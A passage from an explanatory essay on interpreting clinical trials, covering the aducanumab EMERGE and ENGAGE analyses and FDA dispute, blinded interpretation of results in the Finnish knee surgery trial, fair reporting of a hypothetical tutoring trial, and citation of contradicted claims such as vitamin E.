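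The futility check had used data only up to 26 December 2018. When Biogen ran its planned main analysis on everything collected up to 20 March, EMERGE had succeeded:

| Trial and dose | Difference from placebo | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE, high | −0.39 | −0.69 to −0.09 | 0.012 |
| EMERGE, low | −0.26 | −0.57 to 0.04 | 0.090 |
| ENGAGE, high | +0.03 | −0.26 to 0.33 | 0.833 |
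| ENGAGE, low | −0.18 | −0.47 to 0.11 | 0.225 |

A negative difference means slower decline, so patients on the high dose in EMERGE declined 22% less than those on placebo, while in ENGAGE they declined 2% more. The futility rule had assumed that the drug would work about equally well in both trials, so the disappointing data from ENGAGE had counted against EMERGE too. Biogen and the FDA agreed in June 2019 that it would have been better not to declare futility. That seems reasonable, since stopping a trial early doesn't make the data already collected worthless. But they still had to explain why one trial had succeeded and the other had failed, and in July they began working on the data together.

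### Explaining ENGAGE away

One explanation was that ENGAGE's high-dose group happened to include more patients who declined very fast. Few people with Alzheimer's disease do, but they can have a large effect on an average. The analysts defined fast decliners as patients whose scores had worsened by at least 8 points. There were nine in ENGAGE's high-dose group and four or five in every other group. Leaving out all the fast decliners changed the high-dose result in ENGAGE from 2% worse than placebo to 6% better, which would close only a third of the gap with EMERGE. Leaving out patients because of how they fared would also hide any harm if the drug had made them worse, although Dunn reports no evidence that it had.

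The other explanation was the dose. Carriers of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease are more prone to brain swelling on the drug, so Biogen at first limited carriers in the high-dose group to 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, then raised the limit to 10 during the trials. EMERGE enrolled its patients later, and more of them got the full dose. When the analysts looked only at patients who could have received all 14 full doses, the drug seemed to work about equally well in both trials.

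This is better than the tutoring team's comparison of keen pupils with everyone else, because the analysts grouped patients by their genes and by the version of the protocol they had joined under, so they could compare treated patients with placebo patients of the same kind. But Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, had a strong reply. In ENGAGE, the low dose had done better than the high dose. Too little of the drug might explain why high-dose patients in ENGAGE did worse than those in EMERGE, but it can't easily explain why they did worse than patients who got even less. Patients without the gene variant were due to receive 10 milligrams from the start, yet they seemed to benefit less than the carriers. Dunn himself called lower exposure only a "small but contributing factor".

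The sceptics also had a post hoc explanation. Massie noticed that placebo patients in EMERGE who carried the gene variant and had joined after the dose change had declined unusually fast, and suggested that this had made the drug look good. Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, tested this by calculating the drug's effect separately for patients who had joined before and after the change. He got −0.35 and −0.38, so the later placebo patients didn't explain the result. The advisers who later reviewed the drug still seem to have found Massie's argument persuasive.

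It helps to separate all these analyses by when somebody chose them:

| Choice | Timing |
|---|---|
| Main outcome, statistical model and futility rule | in the plan of September 2018 |
| Amyloid scans | planned, but not as the main outcome |
| Using data only up to 20 March 2019 | added in November 2019, after Biogen and the FDA had discussed the results |
| Leaving out fast decliners | post hoc |
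| Looking only at patients who could have had every full dose | post hoc |
| Comparing placebo patients before and after the dose change | post hoc |

The cut-off date is the least worrying of the later choices, because 20 March was the last day before patients and doctors learned that the trials had stopped.

### The disagreement inside the FDA

Krudys's best argument rested on EMERGE and a smaller early trial, and did not depend on explaining ENGAGE away. EMERGE had met its planned main outcome under its planned analysis. Patients on the high dose had also done significantly better on three other planned measures of memory, thinking and daily life, which were only modestly correlated with one another. The early trial also suggested a benefit. The FDA's clinical pharmacologists agreed with him, and their simulations suggested that the whole pattern of results would be extremely unlikely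 if the drug did nothing.

Massie thought that only the planned comparisons were valid, and that they had produced one positive trial and one negative trial of the same size and design. He saw no good reason to believe one over the other. Nearly half the patients had no final measurement because the trials had stopped early, and the earlier trial was mainly meant to test safety. The additional measures in EMERGE are also weaker support than they look, because they came from the same patients. If the high-dose group happened to contain people who would have declined slowly anyway, it would have done better on all the measures.

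A simple calculation supports some of what each reviewer believed. The two high-dose results differ by 0.42 points, with a standard error of about 0.22, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty even if the drug worked equally well in both trials. Chance could therefore have made the drug look worse than it is in ENGAGE, as the pharmacologists thought, but it could just as easily have made the drug look better than it is in EMERGE. Averaging the two results, with slightly more weight on the more precise one, gives −0.17 points, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.04. That is less than half the benefit in EMERGE, and it is compatible with no benefit at all. Nobody had planned this average, but it treats the two trials alike.

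The FDA did not treat the trials alike when it consulted outside advisers in November 2020. Its *Draft Questions* (2020) asked them to consider EMERGE "independently and without regard for Study 301" (ENGAGE). Only one of the eleven advisers thought that EMERGE, viewed this way, was strong evidence that the drug worked, while eight disagreed and two were uncertain. When asked whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence in light of everything else, ten said no and one was uncertain. *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) reports that the advisers objected to the framing of the questions as well as to the drug. Some also complained that the FDA and Biogen had written a joint briefing document, which made it hard to tell their views apart.

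### Approval on a different outcome

The FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval on 7 June 2021. This route allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it changes something "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, on condition that the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA based its decision on the drug's reduction of amyloid, which was clear in all three trials, and not on evidence that it slowed decline. A letter from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021) pointed out that the advisers had never discussed accelerated approval.

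Dunn acknowledged that companies often ask to switch to a biological measure after a trial fails, and that such rescue attempts are typically inappropriate. He thought aducanumab was different because amyloid is a defining feature of the disease, the evidence that the drug removed it was overwhelming, and EMERGE gave some direct evidence of benefit. Across the three trials, groups with more amyloid removal generally declined more slowly.

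The exception was the high-dose group in ENGAGE, whose patients lost about five-sixths as much amyloid as those in EMERGE but did no better than patients on placebo. A doubtful reader would question whether removing amyloid helps, but Dunn treated the result as an anomaly in an otherwise consistent pattern. Sylva Collins, who directed the FDA's Office of Biostatistics, dissented and wrote that the evidence was insufficient for any kind of approval.

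Biogen gave up on aducanumab in 2024. Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?* links to its report that the confirmatory trial would end in May and that Biogen would withdraw the licence in November. The trial therefore never settled whether the drug worked. A similar antibody, lecanemab, slowed decline by 0.45 points in a trial of about 1,800 patients, so the people who believed in EMERGE may have been right about aducanumab, though they could still have been wrong about why ENGAGE failed.

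### Writing the conclusion before the code is broken

Analysis blinding hides the result while a team chooses its methods. Järvinen, Sihvonen and colleagues (2014), in *Blinded interpretation of study results can feasibly and effectively diminish interpretation bias*, describe a further step for the stage when the team decides what the result means. The team sees the whole result, but not which group had the treatment:

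1. A statistician labels the groups A and B and gives the team the results.
2. The team writes one conclusion assuming that A had the treatment, and another assuming that B did.
3. Everyone signs the document and agrees to make no more changes.
4. Someone breaks the code, and the team uses the conclusion that applies.

The Danish researcher Peter Gøtzsche had proposed a more demanding version in the 1990s, in which the team writes two complete papers. One of Järvinen's co-authors led an attempt at this in 2004 and found it exhausting, because every author had to comment on several drafts of both papers. The team running a later trial of treatments for broken shinbones replaced the second paper with short, signed minutes, which took only slightly longer than agreeing on a single interpretation.

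Suppose the tutoring team had done the same. The statistician reports that group A scored 1.0 points higher than group B, and that girls in A scored 4 points higher than girls in B. The team might sign this:

| | If A had the tutors | If B had the tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Tutored pupils scored 1.0 points higher (−1.7 to 3.7). This counts against our prediction of 4. | Tutored pupils scored 1.0 points lower (−3.7 to 1.7). This counts against our prediction of 4. |
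| Girls | Tutored girls scored 4 points higher. We looked at nine subgroups, so this may well be chance. | Tutored girls scored 4 points lower. We looked at nine subgroups, so this may well be chance. |
| Advice | Schools should not buy the program on this evidence. | Schools should not buy the program on this evidence. |

The row about girls is the useful one because a team that believes in tutoring could easily persuade itself that tutors help girls, but would be unlikely to announce that tutors harm them. If the team would attribute a harmful effect to chance, it should attribute the beneficial effect to chance too.

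### The Finnish knee trial

Järvinen and colleagues used the method in a trial that compared sham surgery with a common knee operation, in which surgeons trim worn, torn cartilage. The team wrote down its background assumptions, summarised the results for groups A and B, and signed two interpretations, one assuming that group A had had the real operation and the other that group B had. At twelve months the two groups had practically the same results, so the main conclusion was the same in both interpretations.

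The team also asked Gordon Guyatt, who had not worked on the trial, to examine both interpretations. Guyatt suspected that the researchers would have liked a definitive finding of no benefit. He thought they had been too quick to dismiss the differences between the groups at two months in knee symptoms and pain after exercise. He advised them to acknowledge that the operation probably had a temporary effect, good or bad. The journal's reviewers shared his concern.

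The researchers rechecked the data and realised they had neglected differences between the groups before surgery. Once they adjusted for these, the difference at two months disappeared, and they kept their original interpretation. Adjusting for patients' starting scores is good practice, so they were probably right. But Guyatt's review came only after they first submitted the paper, so they already knew which group was which when they looked for a reason to discount the awkward finding. In their own article, they advise labelling changes made after breaking the code as exploratory.

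The example also shows that people can be biased towards a null result, and that signing two versions doesn't remove a bias that affects both. An outsider was able to notice the problem because the team had put its reasoning in writing.

Järvinen and colleagues report that two teams found blinded interpretation practical and useful, but they did not test whether it reduces bias, despite the word "effectively" in their title. Nobody has randomly assigned trials to blinded or ordinary interpretation and then compared the amount of spin in the papers, which would be a fairly simple experiment. Blinded interpretation would also fail if other data revealed the groups. In the aducanumab trials, scans showed brain swelling in 35% of patients on the 10-milligram dose and 3% of those on placebo, so anyone who saw the table of side effects would have known which group was which.

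### A fair report of an unexpected result

The tutoring team could put nearly everything a reader needs into one paragraph:

> We predicted that tutoring would raise reading scores by 4 points. Tutored pupils scored 1.0 points higher than untutored pupils (95% interval −1.7 to 3.7), which counts against that prediction. After seeing the result, we corrected a scoring error at one school, which raised the difference from 0.8 to 1.0 points. Another school started five weeks late, which could explain less than 0.1 points of the shortfall. We also examined nine subgroups and seven other outcomes. Two of these sixteen comparisons, girls' scores and school attendance, had p-values below 0.05, which could easily happen by chance. A smaller benefit than we predicted remains possible.

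The main outcome comes first, next to the prediction, so that readers can find it easily. The number of comparisons, sixteen, matters because a reader who saw only the results for girls and attendance would give those results much more weight. If the sixteen comparisons were independent and tutoring had no effect, at least two would reach p < 0.05 about 19% of the time.

The team should also avoid reporting only that the result was "not statistically significant", which readers may take to mean that the trial was uninformative. A gain of 1.0 is about eight times as probable if tutoring adds nothing as it is if tutoring adds 4 points. That is fairly strong evidence against the original prediction, but it is weak evidence on whether tutoring adds one or two points. This matters for planning the next trial, because a trial designed to detect 2 points needs about four times as many pupils as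 one designed to detect 4.

### Defending a contradicted treatment

Researchers may overlook a failed trial even when it is reported fairly. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) examined how later articles cited two famous studies from 1993, which had found less heart disease among people who took vitamin E. The studies were observational, meaning that the researchers had not assigned anyone to take the vitamin. Large randomised trials, including a particularly prominent one in 2000, later found no such benefit. Yet in 2005, half of the articles that cited the 1993 studies were still favourable to vitamin E.

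The same was true of two other treatments. In 2006, about 62% of the articles citing an influential paper on beta-carotene and cancer still took a favourable view, a decade after trials had contradicted it. The figure was also about 62% for the claim that oestrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease, which trials had contradicted only two years earlier. The share of scientists who still believed in the treatments was lower, because people who have stopped believing a claim have less reason to cite it. But a reader could easily have come across the old claims in new articles.

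Defenders of vitamin E and oestrogen disputed the contradicting trials by pointing to biases in how patients were selected or information was collected, and to differences in the patients, doses, other treatments and outcomes. Some of these arguments may have been good, and a careful reader could at least have checked them. The articles that favoured beta-carotene did not discuss the contradicting trials.
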